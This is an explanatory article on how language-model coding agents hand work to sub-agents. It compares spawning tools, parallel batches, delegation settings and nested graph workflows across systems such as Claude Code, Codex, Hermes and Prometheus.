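# How language-model agents delegate work to sub-agents

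## What a sub-agent is and why an agent would use one

A sub-agent is an AI agent that another agent starts to do part of a job. The agent that hands over the work is called the parent, and the sub-agent is called the child. The child works separately and sends back a report. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use sub-agents to search large codebases, run tests and review changes. Research assistants use them to follow several lines of research on the web at once.

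### The loop a single agent runs

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it can't open a file or run a program by itself. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in an ordinary program, called the harness, which sends text to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. The smallest harness in the study, Mini-SWE-Agent's, has about 100 lines of Python, while the largest have around a million lines.

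*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request, "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", through Codex's harness. The harness adds the request to the end of a much longer text, which contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the current directory. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and what to do with it, in this case using the command line to print the README file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends it all back to the model, which can now use the file's contents to request an edit. This repeats until the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool call. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, as in Bolin's example, a new round starts with the entire earlier exchange still in the text.

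A model's context is the text available to it at a given step. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that its input and output can take up together. Codex sends the full history with every call, so if each step adds *k* tokens, the *n*th call carries about *nk* tokens, and all *n* calls together carry about *kn*²/2. After a hundred steps of 1,000 tokens each, the context is 100,000 tokens long and the agent has sent about five million tokens in total. Providers use caching to reuse earlier computation for the unchanged start of the text. Bolin writes that this makes the computation needed to run the model grow linearly instead of quadratically. But caching doesn't shorten the context, so a file that the agent opened at step three to check one line is still there at step ninety.

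Harnesses can also compact a long context. Codex does this when the context passes a set size, replacing the history with a shorter version. But the agent gets no warning if the summary is bad. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source agent framework, points out that if compaction drops a constraint the user stated early on, later steps build on the faulty record and the agent can't recover the original. Sub-agents instead keep bulky material out of the parent's context from the start.

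### One delegation from start to finish

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* works through a Claude Code session, with representative token counts, in which a user asks the agent to fix a login bug. The harness loads 7,850 tokens of instructions, notes and tool names before the user's 45-token request arrives. The agent then reads four files totaling 6,900 tokens, searches the code, edits two files and runs the tests, all of which stays in the context.

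Then the user asks the parent to use a sub-agent to research how the code handles session timeouts, and to fix that as well. The parent writes a 120-token brief, the instructions the child will work from. It sends the brief in a tool call, much as it would send a command, but this time the harness responds by starting a second agent loop with a new context.

That context starts with a short set of general instructions (900 tokens), the child's own copy of the project's instruction file (1,800), its tools and skills (970), and the brief. According to Anthropic's guide to sub-agents, an ordinary child receives neither the parent's conversation history nor the files the parent has already read. (A fork is the exception, because it starts with some or all of the parent's conversation.) Nothing in this child's context therefore mentions the login bug. The child calls tools like any other agent,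 reads 6,100 tokens of files, and finishes with a written answer. The harness returns that 420-token answer to the parent as the result of the tool call, just as it would return the short output of a slow command.

Delegating added about 500 tokens to the parent's context, counting the call and the report, whereas reading the files directly would have added 6,100. But the child took in 3,790 tokens of set-up before it opened a file, so the two agents together loaded more text than one agent would have. Whether delegating reduces the total number of tokens processed depends on how many more steps the parent would have kept those files in context for. In this small example, the parent saves under 3% of a 200,000-token window, which hardly justifies delegating. The saving starts to matter when the side task reads fifty files, or when there are twenty side tasks.

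The parent also pays in knowledge. If the child skimmed past a second timeout setting, nothing in those 420 tokens will reveal it.

### Why delegate

The first reason vendors tend to give for using sub-agents is to keep the parent's context short. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes two related problems: "context pollution", where noisy output such as test logs buries useful information, and "context rot", where performance degrades as a conversation fills with less relevant detail. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a programmer adding a feature to a large codebase. Small questions keep coming up during the work, such as how an existing service checks logins, where the shared function for formatting dates is, and whether the design system already has a similar component. Each answer might fit in a line or two, but finding it can mean opening many files.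 A child can read those files and return only the answer to the parent.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a bigcontext window wouldn't make sub-agents unnecessary. They cite a 2024 finding that models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text, whatever the size of the window. That finding comes from older models, so we can't tell from it how severe the problem is in current ones.

Several sub-agents can also work at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a request to list all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent that split the job among sub-agents found the correct answer, while a single agent searching step by step failed to find it. The task suits parallel work unusually well because looking up one company's board doesn't depend on looking up another's.

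The programmer Willison (2025) asked Claude Code to use sub-agents to document the page templates of Datasette, an open-source project. It started five in parallel, which took between 73 and 115 seconds each and used about 422,000 tokens in total. The parallel stage could therefore finish in under two minutes, while running the same five in a row would have taken 503 seconds, or more than eight minutes. This comparison probably slightly overstates the time saved, because a single agent would have had to read any shared code only once.

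The remaining reason is specialisation, since a child can have different instructions, tools or a different model from its parent. The sample "code-improver" in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* has all three. It is defined in a short text file, with instructions to explain each problem it finds, show the current code and offer a better version. The file also lists three tools, for reading files, searching their contents and finding them by name, and sets the model to Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. Limiting a child's tools is more reliable than instructing it to leave files alone, because the model might ignore the instruction but can't edit a file without an editing tool or a command line. Choosing the model separately mostly saves money and time, since a light job like scanning files can go to a cheaper model while the parent stays on a stronger one.

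Specialised instructions by themselves are a weak reason to start a child. The parent could simply load them into its own context.

### Near relatives

Instructions that an agent loads in this way are often called a skill, which is a reusable file of knowledge or procedure, such as a checklist for releasing software. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* distinguishes a skill, which adds to the context of the agent that loads it, from a sub-agent, which works in a separate context. A sub-agent can also start with several skills already loaded.

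A sub-agent runs a second loop in which a model picks actions and sees their results. A plain function call has no such loop. When an agent runs a search command, for example, the harness executes fixed code and returns the output. Running the command in the background doesn't add a second loop either; Anthropic notes that background shell commands in Claude Code don't start a new agent. Some cases are borderline. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* includes a "summarizer" that a main agent can call as a tool. It's built as an agent with its own instructions, but it has no tools, so it does little more than a single model call would.

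OpenAI contrasts that arrangement, in which a manager calls specialists and keeps ownership of the reply, with a hand-off, in which another agent takes control of the conversation. For example, a triage agent on a customer-service line decides that a question is about billing and passes the customer to the billing agent, which writes the next reply itself and doesn't report back. With a sub-agent, the parent remains responsible for the final answer, so it has to decide how to use what the child returns.

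In a debate, several agents answer the same question separately, criticise one another and perhaps revise their answers, and then a vote or a judge picks the result, so the work is not divided as it is in delegation. Agent teams fall somewhere between debate and delegation. As Anthropic describes them, team members share a task list, claim work from it and talk to each other directly, whereas sub-agents report back to the main agent. The distinction between teams and sub-agents has become less clear because Claude Code now lets named sub-agents send each other messages, though they still normally report to the main agent.

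### From role-play to standard feature

Early multi-agent systems were organized much like companies. Barbaste and colleagues trace such systems in software engineering back to frameworks that first appeared in 2023. MetaGPT gave separate agents the jobs of product manager, architect and engineer. ChatDev ran a development pipeline as a chain of chats between role-playing agents, and AutoGen offered a general framework for conversations among agents. In MetaGPT and ChatDev, people set most of the roles and the order of steps in advance.

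ReDel, a research toolkit from 2024, left much more to the model. In its delegation scheme, an agent has a tool that accepts instructions and starts a sub-agent to follow them. The sub-agent can do the work itself or split it into smaller pieces and delegate again, so no one has to decide beforehand how many agents there will be or what each is for.

Coding agents then adopted the tool-call version. In June 2025 Willison intercepted the traffic between Claude Code and its model and found a tool for launching a sub-agent that could search and read files but not change them. He had been sceptical of multi-agent systems until that month, when Anthropic's account of its research system changed his mind. OpenAI's older manual page, *Multi-agents*, describes the feature in Codex as experimental, and users had to switch it on. In the page that replaced it, *Subagents*, the feature is on by default.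 By July 2026, nine of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined supported some form of multi-agent work. None of the eleven ran on AutoGen or any other general-purpose agent framework, so the teams that adopted the idea each built their own version.

### Who decides when to hand over work

In the Claude Code session above, the user asked for a sub-agent. Often nobody asks, and either the model or a developer decides when to delegate. In explicit spawning, the model starts a sub-agent through a tool call whenever delegation looks useful. In implicit subgraph nesting, a developer writes a graph of steps in which one step contains a smaller graph with its own model calls. The inner graph runs whenever execution reaches that step, whether or not the model would have chosen to delegate.

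Zhu and colleagues argue that fixed workflows are easy to inspect but adapt poorly when a task is structured differently from what the developer expected. In their view, free-running agents do adapt, but they can be hard to trace and they delegate unreliably. A supposed orchestrator may do most of the reasoning itself and never produce a division of labour that anyone could check.

Some designs split the decision between the model and a program. In SemaClaw, a model draws up the graph of tasks and an ordinary scheduler executes it. Claude Code can write a script that runs many sub-agents and determines what happens next. Even in these designs, the builder must choose, at each point where work might change hands, whether the model decides at that moment or the program fixes the decision in advance.

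## Letting the model start sub-agents through tools

In explicit spawning, the model starts a child by calling a tool, just as it does to read files or run commands. How much the model decides depends on which arguments that tool accepts and whether the harness also offers tools for managing a child that is already running. In Mistral Vibe, a coding agent, the model decides little beyond whether to delegate and what to ask for. OpenAI's Codex also lets the model message, interrupt and reuse its children.

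### A single tool that blocks

Mistral Vibe has one delegation tool, `task`. Barbaste and colleagues found in the source code that when the model calls `task`, the harness builds a second instance of its ordinary agent loop inside the same program, with a fresh configuration, its own session folder and an empty message history. When this sub-agent finishes, the harness gives the parent the sub-agent's messages and summaries of its tool results. The tool is blocking, meaning the parent can't do anything else until it returns.

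The call also specifies a profile for the child, but the harness accepts only profiles that have a sub-agent tag. So far, only `explore`, a profile for looking around a codebase, has one. The check stops a parent from accidentally handing work to a profile that can write files.

Blocking prevents the parent and child from editing the same file at once, and the parent can't continue without the child's report. But five one-minute look-ups take five minutes, so Vibe gets a shorter context but no speedup from parallel work. The parent also can't correct a child that has misinterpreted its instructions, because the parent is paused while the child runs.

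### Choosing from a menu of specialists

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, also has a tool named `task`, but its model has more sub-agents to choose from. The built-in ones include `general` and a read-only `explore`, and users can add their own in configuration or Markdown files. They can also have a model write the definition, which consists of a name, a note on when to use the sub-agent, and its instructions. When the model picks a sub-agent, the harness runs the same loop as the parent in a new session and records which session is the parent.

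If the model puts several `task` calls in one message, OpenCode runs the children at the same time. The model can also continue an earlier child's work by passing that child's identifier. If a child runs in the background, OpenCode later inserts its result into the parent's conversation as though the user had sent it.

With a menu like this, a person defines in advance what each specialist knows and may do, and the model chooses among them based mostly on a few lines of description. Claude Code works the same way. Its tool, called Agent since version 2.1.63 and Task before that, takes a sub-agent type, and Anthropic advises users to write clear descriptions because Claude relies on them to decide when to delegate. The descriptions take up room in the parent's context whether or not the model uses the agents, so a long menu can use up much of the space that delegation is supposed to save.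 Claude Code warns users when the descriptions of their own sub-agents together pass 15,000 tokens, nearly twice what the harness loaded at the start of the login-bug session.

Overlapping entries are another problem. Codex has three built-in sub-agents, `default`, `worker` and `explorer`. When OpenAI made them generally available in March 2026, Willison (2026) wrote in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* that he couldn't tell how `worker` differed from `default`, and guessed from an example that `worker` was meant for large numbers of small tasks. OpenAI describes `worker` as an agent for implementation and fixes and `default` as a general-purpose fallback, so a fix could reasonably go to either.

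Some harnesses let the model adjust a specialist when starting it. A Claude Code parent can request a different model or level of reasoning effort, and when it calls the built-in Explore agent, it specifies a quick, medium or very thorough search.

Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, relies much more on the brief. Its `delegate_task` tool takes a goal and context. In one example from Nous Research's *Delegation & Parallel Work*, the goal is to review a web application's login code for security problems and fix them. The context gives the project folder, the programming language and libraries, three files to read, the command that runs the tests and the weaknesses to look for. The model can describe any specialist this way, but it can't choose the specialist's tools. Nous Research left out a parameter for that so that a parent can't give a child abilities it doesn't have itself.

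### Managing a child after it has started

OpenAI's Codex has had two sets of tools for managing child agents. The documentation of an Elixir library for Codex lists the older set: `spawn_agent`, `send_input`, `resume_agent`, `wait` and `close_agent`. That set identified children by opaque session numbers in a flat list, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Multi-Agent v2*. The newer set, which OpenAI introduced in stages during early 2026, gives each child an address that resembles a file path. For example, if the main agent starts a reviewer at `/root/reviewer`, a tester that the reviewer starts is at `/root/reviewer/tester`.

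OpenAI also offers delegation to programmers who build applications on its models. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* lists the six actions the model can take there. In this list, a turn is one stretch of work from an input to the agent's reply.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a child and gives it its first task |
| `send_message` | Leaves a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn |
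| `followup_task` | Gives an existing child more work and starts or resumes its turn |
| `wait_agent` | Waits for an update to arrive in the caller's mailbox |
| `interrupt_agent` | Stops another agent's current turn but keeps its context |
| `list_agents` | Returns the tree of agents, their statuses and the last task each received |

Whether a parent should send a message or assign a follow-up task depends on whether the child is still working. Suppose a parent asks a child to compare three database libraries, then discovers that the project's licence rules one of them out. A message is enough if the child is still working. If the child has finished, the message will sit in its queue, and the parent has to assign a follow-up task to get a revised comparison. The parent therefore needs to know which children are still running, which is presumably why the newer set includes a tool for listing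 them.

The set of tools a Codex user gets depends on the model. (Barbaste and colleagues assign the two lists of tools to the opposite versions, apparently by mistake, since Vaughan places `send_message` and `followup_task` in the newer one.) In July 2026 GPT-5.6-Luna, the smallest model in its family, still used the older set, while the larger Sol and Terra used the newer one. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex encrypts the newer version's messages to children, so a person who reads the parent's log afterwards can't see what the parent asked for. A modified version of Codex from outside OpenAI kept a readable copy in the log while still sending the child only the encrypted text, so encrypting the messages doesn't require giving up a readable log. Until OpenAI fixed the problem, Vaughan's simplest workaround was to use Luna, the weakest model, because it still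 had the older tools.

Only the model can call these tools. A program that uses Codex through the Elixir library can turn on delegation and set limits, but by design the library has no function for starting a sub-agent. The program can only request one through its prompt to the model.

Claude Code has moved in the same direction as Codex. In the login-bug session, the child's answer came back as the result of the tool call that started it. Under the current defaults, a child that the main agent starts runs in the background, and its answer arrives in a later turn as a notification. While the child runs, the parent can redirect it with a tool called SendMessage. The same tool resumes a finished child with its full history, including earlier tool calls and reasoning, so the parent can ask a follow-up question without making the child read the same material again. The parent can't resume the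 built-in Explore and Plan agents after they answer, because they return no identifier.

When children run in the background, neither the parent nor anyone reading the log can assume from a successful tool call that a child has finished its task. OpenAI warns developers that this applies to both "create" and "wait" actions. Waiting ends when any update arrives, so a parent with five children running may have to wait several times before it has all five reports.

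### What Codex does when the model calls the tool

Barbaste and colleagues traced what the Codex harness does when the model requests an `explorer`, for example to find out where a payment system retries failed requests.

Codex first reserves a slot for the child, since it limits how many agents can be open at once and keeps a register of all live agents in the session. It then copies the parent's sandbox, which restricts what commands can touch, and the parent's rules about which commands may run. Next, it determines how much of the parent's conversation the child inherits, which can be all of it, the most recent turns or none. It creates a thread, Codex's term for one agent's line of work, containing that history, and sends a notification that a new session has started. From then on, messages between the two agents pass through an input queue, each labelled as a spawn, a message, a follow-up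 or a result, and the harness records which agent started which.

The harness also has to settle which model the child runs on. Codex looks first at what the parent asked for in the call, then at the user's default for sub-agents, and then at the parent's own model. But if the child's definition file names a model, OpenAI gives the file priority over all of these. Claude Code does the opposite: under its ordinary settings, a model that the parent requests in the call overrides the one in the definition. So a team that writes a cheap model into a reviewer's definition can count on it in Codex, whereas in Claude Code the parent may choose something more expensive. (Claude Code does have a separate setting that forces one model on nearly all sub-agents.)

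Every step in this sequence is ordinary code, so the child reliably gets its slot, restrictions and history, but no step checks whether the brief makes sense.

### Starting many children with one call

Calling a tool once per child is repetitive when there are hundreds of similar jobs. For these, Codex has had a tool, `spawn_agents_on_csv`, that starts one child for each row of a table. In OpenAI's example, the parent creates a file listing every component of a website's front end, with columns for path and owner. It then writes the instruction "Review {path} owned by {owner}" and requires each child to return the path, a risk, a summary and any follow-up. The harness fills in the path and owner from each row, limits how many children run at once, waits for the whole batch to finish and writes the combined results to a new table.

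Each child must call a second tool, `report_agent_job_result`, exactly once. If a child stops without doing so, Codex marks that row with an error. Each child has 30 minutes unless the caller sets a different limit. The output keeps the original columns and adds each row's status, last error and result.

A program working through a table won't lose track and skip a few components, as a parent making 300 separate calls might. But the parent writes only one brief, so any ambiguity in it reaches every child.

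This tool may no longer exist, so it's worth checking before relying on it. OpenAI described it in detail in June 2026, warning that it was experimental, and Barbaste and colleagues found it in the July source code. By September it was gone from OpenAI's guide to sub-agents, which suggests that OpenAI may have removed it from the program but doesn't prove it.

AgentSwarm, in Moonshot's coding agent Kimi Code, also starts a batch of sub-agents from one template. The main agent provides the template and the separate assignments, waits for all the sub-agents to finish, and receives a report with their results in order. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares AgentSwarm with the delegation features of Codex and Claude Code. In one of the paper's Kimi Code runs, the work was divided sensibly but the run still ended badly.

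The task was to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences, from its documentation and a working copy of the program. The main agent first wrote the parts that every command would need, including a file reader and a build script. Seventeen and a half minutes into a 40-minute run, it divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents. It assigned each one its own source files to write and told it to compare the results with the original program's output. All 20 started within 11 seconds. The main agent then waited for all of them to finish, assuming that each had up to two hours.

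Two of the 20 sub-agents reported back before the deadline cut off the rest, although five of the other 18 had already written code to the shared folder. The main agent could not combine or test anything in time. Its submission passed 92 of 440 tests, and one of the missing commands was `seq`, whose sub-agent hadn't written its file.

Li and colleagues present this as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often batches fail this way. The parent split the work well, with separate files and a common interface, but it misjudged the time limit. It had no later chance to notice because the tool returned only when every child had finished. In Codex, the main agent continues its own work while its children run, so a parent there could have collected and tested each command as it arrived.

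Hermes's `delegate_task` tool accepts a list of jobs, each with its own goal and context, and starts them together. One of Nous Research's examples starts three sub-agents to research WebAssembly, RISC-V server chips, and quantum computing, with different points to cover for each. The parent has to write every brief, which is practical for three topics but wouldn't be for 300 components. Claude Code's model-written scripts can also launch large batches, but they are closer to the fixed workflows described in the next section.

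### Children in other programs and on other machines

In Mistral Vibe, the child's loop runs inside the parent's program. Pi, an open-source coding agent, runs the child as a separate operating-system process instead. The core is deliberately small and has no delegation tool, but Pi's developers supply an example extension of about 1,000 lines that adds one. Each time the model calls the tool, the extension launches another copy of Pi and reads its output to follow the child's progress and costs.

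The model can ask for one child, up to eight children with four running at a time, or a chain. In a chain, the marker `{previous}` in a brief stands for the preceding child's output, so a parent could have one child find the slow database queries and the next one rewrite them. Separate processes make it hard for one agent's internal state to leak into another's. The drawback is that Pi's parent can't send a child messages during a run, so in this respect it has no more control than Vibe's parent.

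Hermes uses separate processes for larger jobs. In its "Kanban swarm", a planning agent divides the work, several workers carry it out in parallel, another agent verifies it, and a last one combines the results. The agents coordinate by writing to a shared database rather than messaging one another directly.

A sub-agent can run on someone else's computer. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, keeps a registry of named agents, which the model starts with a tool called `invoke_agent`. A registered agent may be a loop on the same machine or a remote agent, and the harness controls both through the same interface. It reaches remote agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that lets agents find each other, prove their identity and exchange messages, even if different companies built them.

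Gemini CLI can also act as a sub-agent. An experimental server lets a remote agent hand work to a copy of Gemini CLI on the user's machine, and reports how much of the model's capacity the work used so the remote side can keep a record. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven systems and found that only Gemini CLI supported delegation across vendors without extra software. However, a harness cannot impose its own sandbox on someone else's computer. Codex can copy a parent's restrictions to a child because it runs both.

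### Why older descriptions no longer fit

OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, used to delegate through `AgentDelegateAction`. A parent agent could have only one delegate at a time, and both recorded their steps in the same event stream. The developers have since rewritten the system and dropped that design.

The new version has two tools, `task` and `delegate`. The `task` tool takes a prompt, a type of sub-agent, a short description and, optionally, an earlier task to resume. Barbaste and colleagues note that it closely resembles Claude Code's tool. Each task gets a separate conversation with its own record of events, and the harness copies the usage figures back to the parent. The `delegate` tool has separate commands for creating sub-agents and for giving them work, and it runs their tasks concurrently. The built-in sub-agents include one for exploring code, one for running shell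 commands and one for web research. Sub-agents can also start their own sub-agents.

Accounts of OpenHands that describe one delegate at a time, sharing its parent's record, were once right but are now wrong on both points. Other descriptions from early 2026 also need checking against the current code. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined thirteen open-source coding agents and identified delegation through an ordinary tool as an emerging theme. Rombaut tied each finding to a fixed version of the code, so readers can verify it, but it holds only for that version. The study left out Claude Code because Anthropic hadn't published its source, so it doesn't cover the Claude Code tool that OpenHands' new tool resembles.

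Even the July survey by Barbaste and colleagues is now partly out of date. They recorded that Hermes ran up to three children at once by default and allowed each one 50 rounds of its loop. By December, Nous Research's documentation listed defaults of ten children and 250 rounds. Claude Code is also changing quickly. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, counted 41 pages added to Claude Code's official documentation and 29 removed between the checks for two successive editions, in August and November 2026.

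### Forbidding, permitting and encouraging delegation

Developers can limit when a model may use its delegation tool, and OpenAI has changed these limits for Codex. In June 2026 it stated that Codex would start sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. The same month, version 0.142 introduced what Vaughan calls delegation modes (*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, 2026). Barbaste and colleagues list three: disabled, only on explicit request, and proactive. A mode can apply to a whole thread or to a single turn.

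By September, Codex on a user's own computer would also delegate if a skill or the project's AGENTS.md file called for it. AGENTS.md holds standing instructions for any agent that works on the project, and often somebody else wrote it, so sub-agents may start without the user having mentioned them. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's hosted service for longer tasks, goes further at its highest setting, Ultra, where the model may delegate whenever parallel work would be considerably faster or better. In Codex, users can remove the delegation tools by setting `agents.enabled` to false. OpenAI's September table of settings has no entry for the three modes.

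Developers who build on OpenAI's models can influence delegation with a sentence. One of the company's sample messages tells the model not to start sub-agents unless the user asks for them, and another tells it to use them when parallel work would "materially improve speed or quality". These instructions only make delegation less or more likely, while switching the feature off prevents it. Li and colleagues needed runs without sub-agents for comparison, so rather than rely on instructions, they turned off both multi-agent options in Codex, disabled the sub-agent tools in Claude Code and switched off swarm mode in Kimi Code.

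By default, Claude Code lets the model delegate without being asked whenever a task seems to match a sub-agent's description. Anthropic suggests adding a phrase such as "use proactively" to the description to make this happen more often. If a user names a sub-agent in an ordinary sentence, the model will usually use it, but the choice is still the model's. Typing @ and selecting the sub-agent guarantees that it runs, though the model still writes its instructions. Users can forbid a particular sub-agent by adding it to a list of denied tools.

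Anthropic also provides a command for testing plugins, the add-on packages that can contain sub-agents. It runs a set of realistic prompts with and without the plugin and scores the results, so a plugin's developer can measure how reliably Claude delegates to the new agent. The existence of this command suggests that a good description doesn't guarantee that Claude will delegate when it should.

The biggest recent change in Claude Code is fork mode, in which Claude can choose to start forks, sub-agents that begin with the parent's conversation. The mode has been on by default in terminal sessions since version 2.1.232 and more widely since version 2.1.302, which Soldani's version checks place between late August and mid-November 2026. While it is on, Claude can't pause for a sub-agent in an ordinary interactive session on the user's machine. To make the parent wait for the report before doing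 anything else, as it did before, the user has to turn fork mode off and then ask Claude to wait.

### What the model has to get right

The main attraction of explicit spawning is that the agent can divide the work according to what it discovers. An agent investigating a crash might read a log, find that the fault could lie in the network code, the database or a recent update, and start one child for each possibility. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for every problem it finds, so a developer couldn't have fixed the number of verifiers beforehand. Li and colleagues found that agents created more children on harder tasks, which suggests that the models adjust to the work, though it doesn't show that the extra children were worth having.

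The model has to recognise when delegating is a bad idea. Nous Research advises against starting a child for a single tool call or a quick edit, and recommends a short script for mechanical work with many steps. OpenAI likewise advises keeping short tasks and interdependent steps with the main agent. The harness doesn't enforce any of this advice, so a model with a delegation tool can start a child just to read one file, and the harness will reserve a slot for it.

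The model also has to describe the job to an agent that has no information about it. Nous Research warns that a child told to "fix the bug we were discussing" can't tell which bug that is. A usable brief would give the type of error, the file, the line number and the function that passes on the bad value. If the brief is vague, a Hermes child can't ask the user for clarification, and a Mistral Vibe child can't ask its parent, which is waiting for it to finish. The child has to guess, and the parent can't tell whether it guessed correctly until the report arrives.

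OpenAI advises developers to prefer a single agent when an application needs "a fixed, deterministic execution graph", meaning the same steps in the same order every time. A developer who needs that and still wants sub-agents cannot let the model decide whether to delegate.

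## Fixing delegation in a graph of nested steps

With implicit subgraph nesting, a developer writes the hand-over into the program as part of a graph that the harness executes like a flowchart.

### Nodes, edges and state

LangGraph is a programming library from the company LangChain for building such graphs. Its documentation describes three parts of a graph. The state is a set of named fields that hold the data the steps share, such as the text of a bug report or the latest test output. A node is an ordinary function that reads the state, does some work, which may include calling a model, and returns changes to the state. An edge determines which node runs next.

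Some edges always lead to the same node, while a conditional edge runs a small function that reads the state and returns the name of the next node. Suppose a node runs a project's tests and writes "pass" or "fail" in a field named `result`. A two-line function on the next edge can end the run if `result` is "pass" and otherwise return to the editing node. Ordinary code therefore controls whether to try again, even if a model wrote the code being tested.

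When a node writes to a field that already has a value, the new value replaces the old one by default. Replacing a list of messages would erase the conversation, so the developer attaches a function that adds new messages to the list. The developer must compile the graph before it can run, and LangGraph then checks the structure for faults such as a node with no connection to the rest.

### A graph inside a node

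LangChain's *Subgraphs* defines a subgraph as a graph used as a node in another graph. How data passes between the two graphs depends on whether they share any state fields.

If the outer graph and the subgraph share fields, the developer can add the subgraph directly, and it reads and writes those fields. It can also have private fields. Agents connected this way often share the field that holds the conversation. That's convenient, but the inner agent then receives everything the outer one has put there, so nesting alone doesn't give it a clean context.

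An older LangChain guide explains that if the two graphs share no fields, adding one directly to the other causes an error. The developer instead writes a wrapper function. Suppose the parent graph has a field `issue_text`, while the subgraph expects a `question` and produces an `answer`. The wrapper copies the issue text into `question`, runs the subgraph, and copies `answer` into a parent field such as `findings`. Everything else the subgraph produced stays in the subgraph. The copied input and output serve the same purpose as the brief and the report in explicit spawning, except that a programmer has chosen in advance what each will contain.

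By default, a subgraph starts fresh each time the parent calls it. A developer can make it keep its state between calls, which might suit a customer-support bot whose billing sub-agent needs the customer's earlier questions. But then the parent can't safely run the same subgraph twice at once, because both runs would write to the same saved record.

### Prometheus, a nested graph that fixes bugs

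Prometheus is an open-source agent that works on reported problems in software projects. *Prometheus* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes four main stages: classifying the issue, reproducing the bug, writing a patch and verifying it. Rombaut examined the code and found a LangGraph program with at least four levels of nesting. The outermost graph takes any issue. It contains a graph for bugs, which contains a graph for bugs that Prometheus has reproduced, which in turn contains a graph that looks for relevant code.

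When the first stage labels an issue as a bug, the reproduction stage writes and runs a test that should trigger the failure. A model then judges from the output whether the reported failure occurred. If it didn't, the stage tries again until it succeeds or reaches its limit. The `reproduced_bug` field records the outcome, and a conditional edge uses it to choose the next step.

When a bug has been reproduced, Prometheus gathers code, plans a fix, edits the files, and runs the new test and some of the project's existing ones. If any test fails, it discards the patch and returns to the analysis. Without a reproduction, no test can show that a fix works, so Prometheus writes several candidate patches, up to five in Pan and colleagues' experiments. It runs existing tests on them and has a model vote among those that pass. Rombaut found that the vote takes up to ten model calls and stops early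 once one patch has an unbeatable lead.

A wrapper passes the issue's title, body and comments from the outer graph to the bug graph. Each node that calls a model has its own message list, so the editing node's input doesn't include everything the analysis node processed. When the program loops back for another attempt, a node named `ResetMessagesNode` clears specific lists. This stops the context from growing with each attempt, so Prometheus doesn't need a model to summarise it. Clearing a list removes everything in it, so if the next attempt needs the error message from the last one, the developer has to store that message in another field.

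The developers also chose each node's tools and model in advance. The editing node has five tools for working with files, the node that writes the reproduction test can only read files, and the node that verifies a fix can only run commands. Prometheus uses a stronger model for analysis, editing and choosing a patch, and a cheaper one for searching the code and running tests. A model can choose among its node's tools, but it can't use any others or move the work to a different stage.

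Separate message lists could make the stages read the same files repeatedly, so Prometheus keeps a shared store of code that earlier searches found and checks it before searching again. When Pan and colleagues tested this on 50 bugs, Prometheus solved 35 for $201 with the store and 28 for $368 without it. The difference of seven bugs could be partly luck in a sample this small. The lower cost is easier to explain, since in one case the version without the store kept retrieving the same three files.

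### Whether a subgraph is a sub-agent

Pan and colleagues call each of the four stages an agent. Rombaut more cautiously counts five systems with explicit spawning and lists Prometheus separately as one that delegates "implicitly through subgraph nesting". Saying that Prometheus has sub-agents may seem odd, because nothing in it decides to create a helper.

Even so, the reproduction stage has its own loop and context, and the harness passes on its result. It lacks only a model's decision to start it, which a sub-agent doesn't need if the harness starts it.

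Many subgraphs wouldn't qualify as sub-agents. One that makes a single model call to label an issue has no loop, and one that reads and writes the parent's message list has no separate context. A subgraph that just runs tests may not use a model. Developers can call any of these an "agent", so readers can't reliably tell from the name on a diagram whether a subgraph qualifies.

The parent's side differs more. A model that has spawned a child reads the child's report and may doubt it. In Prometheus, a function checks the value of `reproduced_bug` after the reproduction stage. If the new test failed only because of a missing library and the model mistook this for the reported bug, the function still sends the work down the route for reproduced bugs. A developer who wants a more thorough check at that point has to add a node for it.

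### One bug, fixed both ways

Suppose a customer in Tokyo complains that a web shop's invoices carry yesterday's date when they're issued early in the morning. The cause is the shop's shared date function, which uses Greenwich time, nine hours behind Tokyo, but the customer blames the PDF export. One team gives the complaint to a nested graph built like Prometheus, and another to a parent agent with a tool for starting sub-agents.

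In the graph, a model reads the complaint and labels it a bug, and an edge sends it to the bug graph. The model chooses the label, but the developer has already decided where each label leads. Both parts are easy to test beforehand. The developer can run the classifier on a few hundred old complaints and count its mistakes. Then, without calling a model, they can fill in each possible label by hand and check that the edge leads to the right place. In the other design, the parent agent might start a child immediately, look at the export code itself first, or ask the customer for an example. The developer can test whether the spawning tool works, but needs many complete runs to learn how often the parent will use it.

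The graph then always tries to reproduce the bug. The wrapper copies the complaint's title, text and comments to the reproduction stage every time, so it can't leave out the word "Tokyo". But it also can't pass on a useful fact that the developer made no field for, such as a recent change to the server. A parent agent that delegates this step writes a new brief, so it can mention the server. It can also forget to mention Tokyo, and the child may then write a test with a London customer, see the correct date and report that there's no bug. The developer can test the reproduction stage on past complaints in either design, but with explicit spawning the briefs used in the test are only guesses at what the parent will write.

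The next step is to find the cause. The graph's analysis node requests code related to the complaint, and a nested search graph returns some from the export module. The editing node receives a plan, changes how the export formats dates, and hands over to the verification node. The parent agent could start three children at once to examine the export, the customer records and the date function, or it could start only one and trust the customer's theory. Each child sees its own assignment and whatever files it opens.

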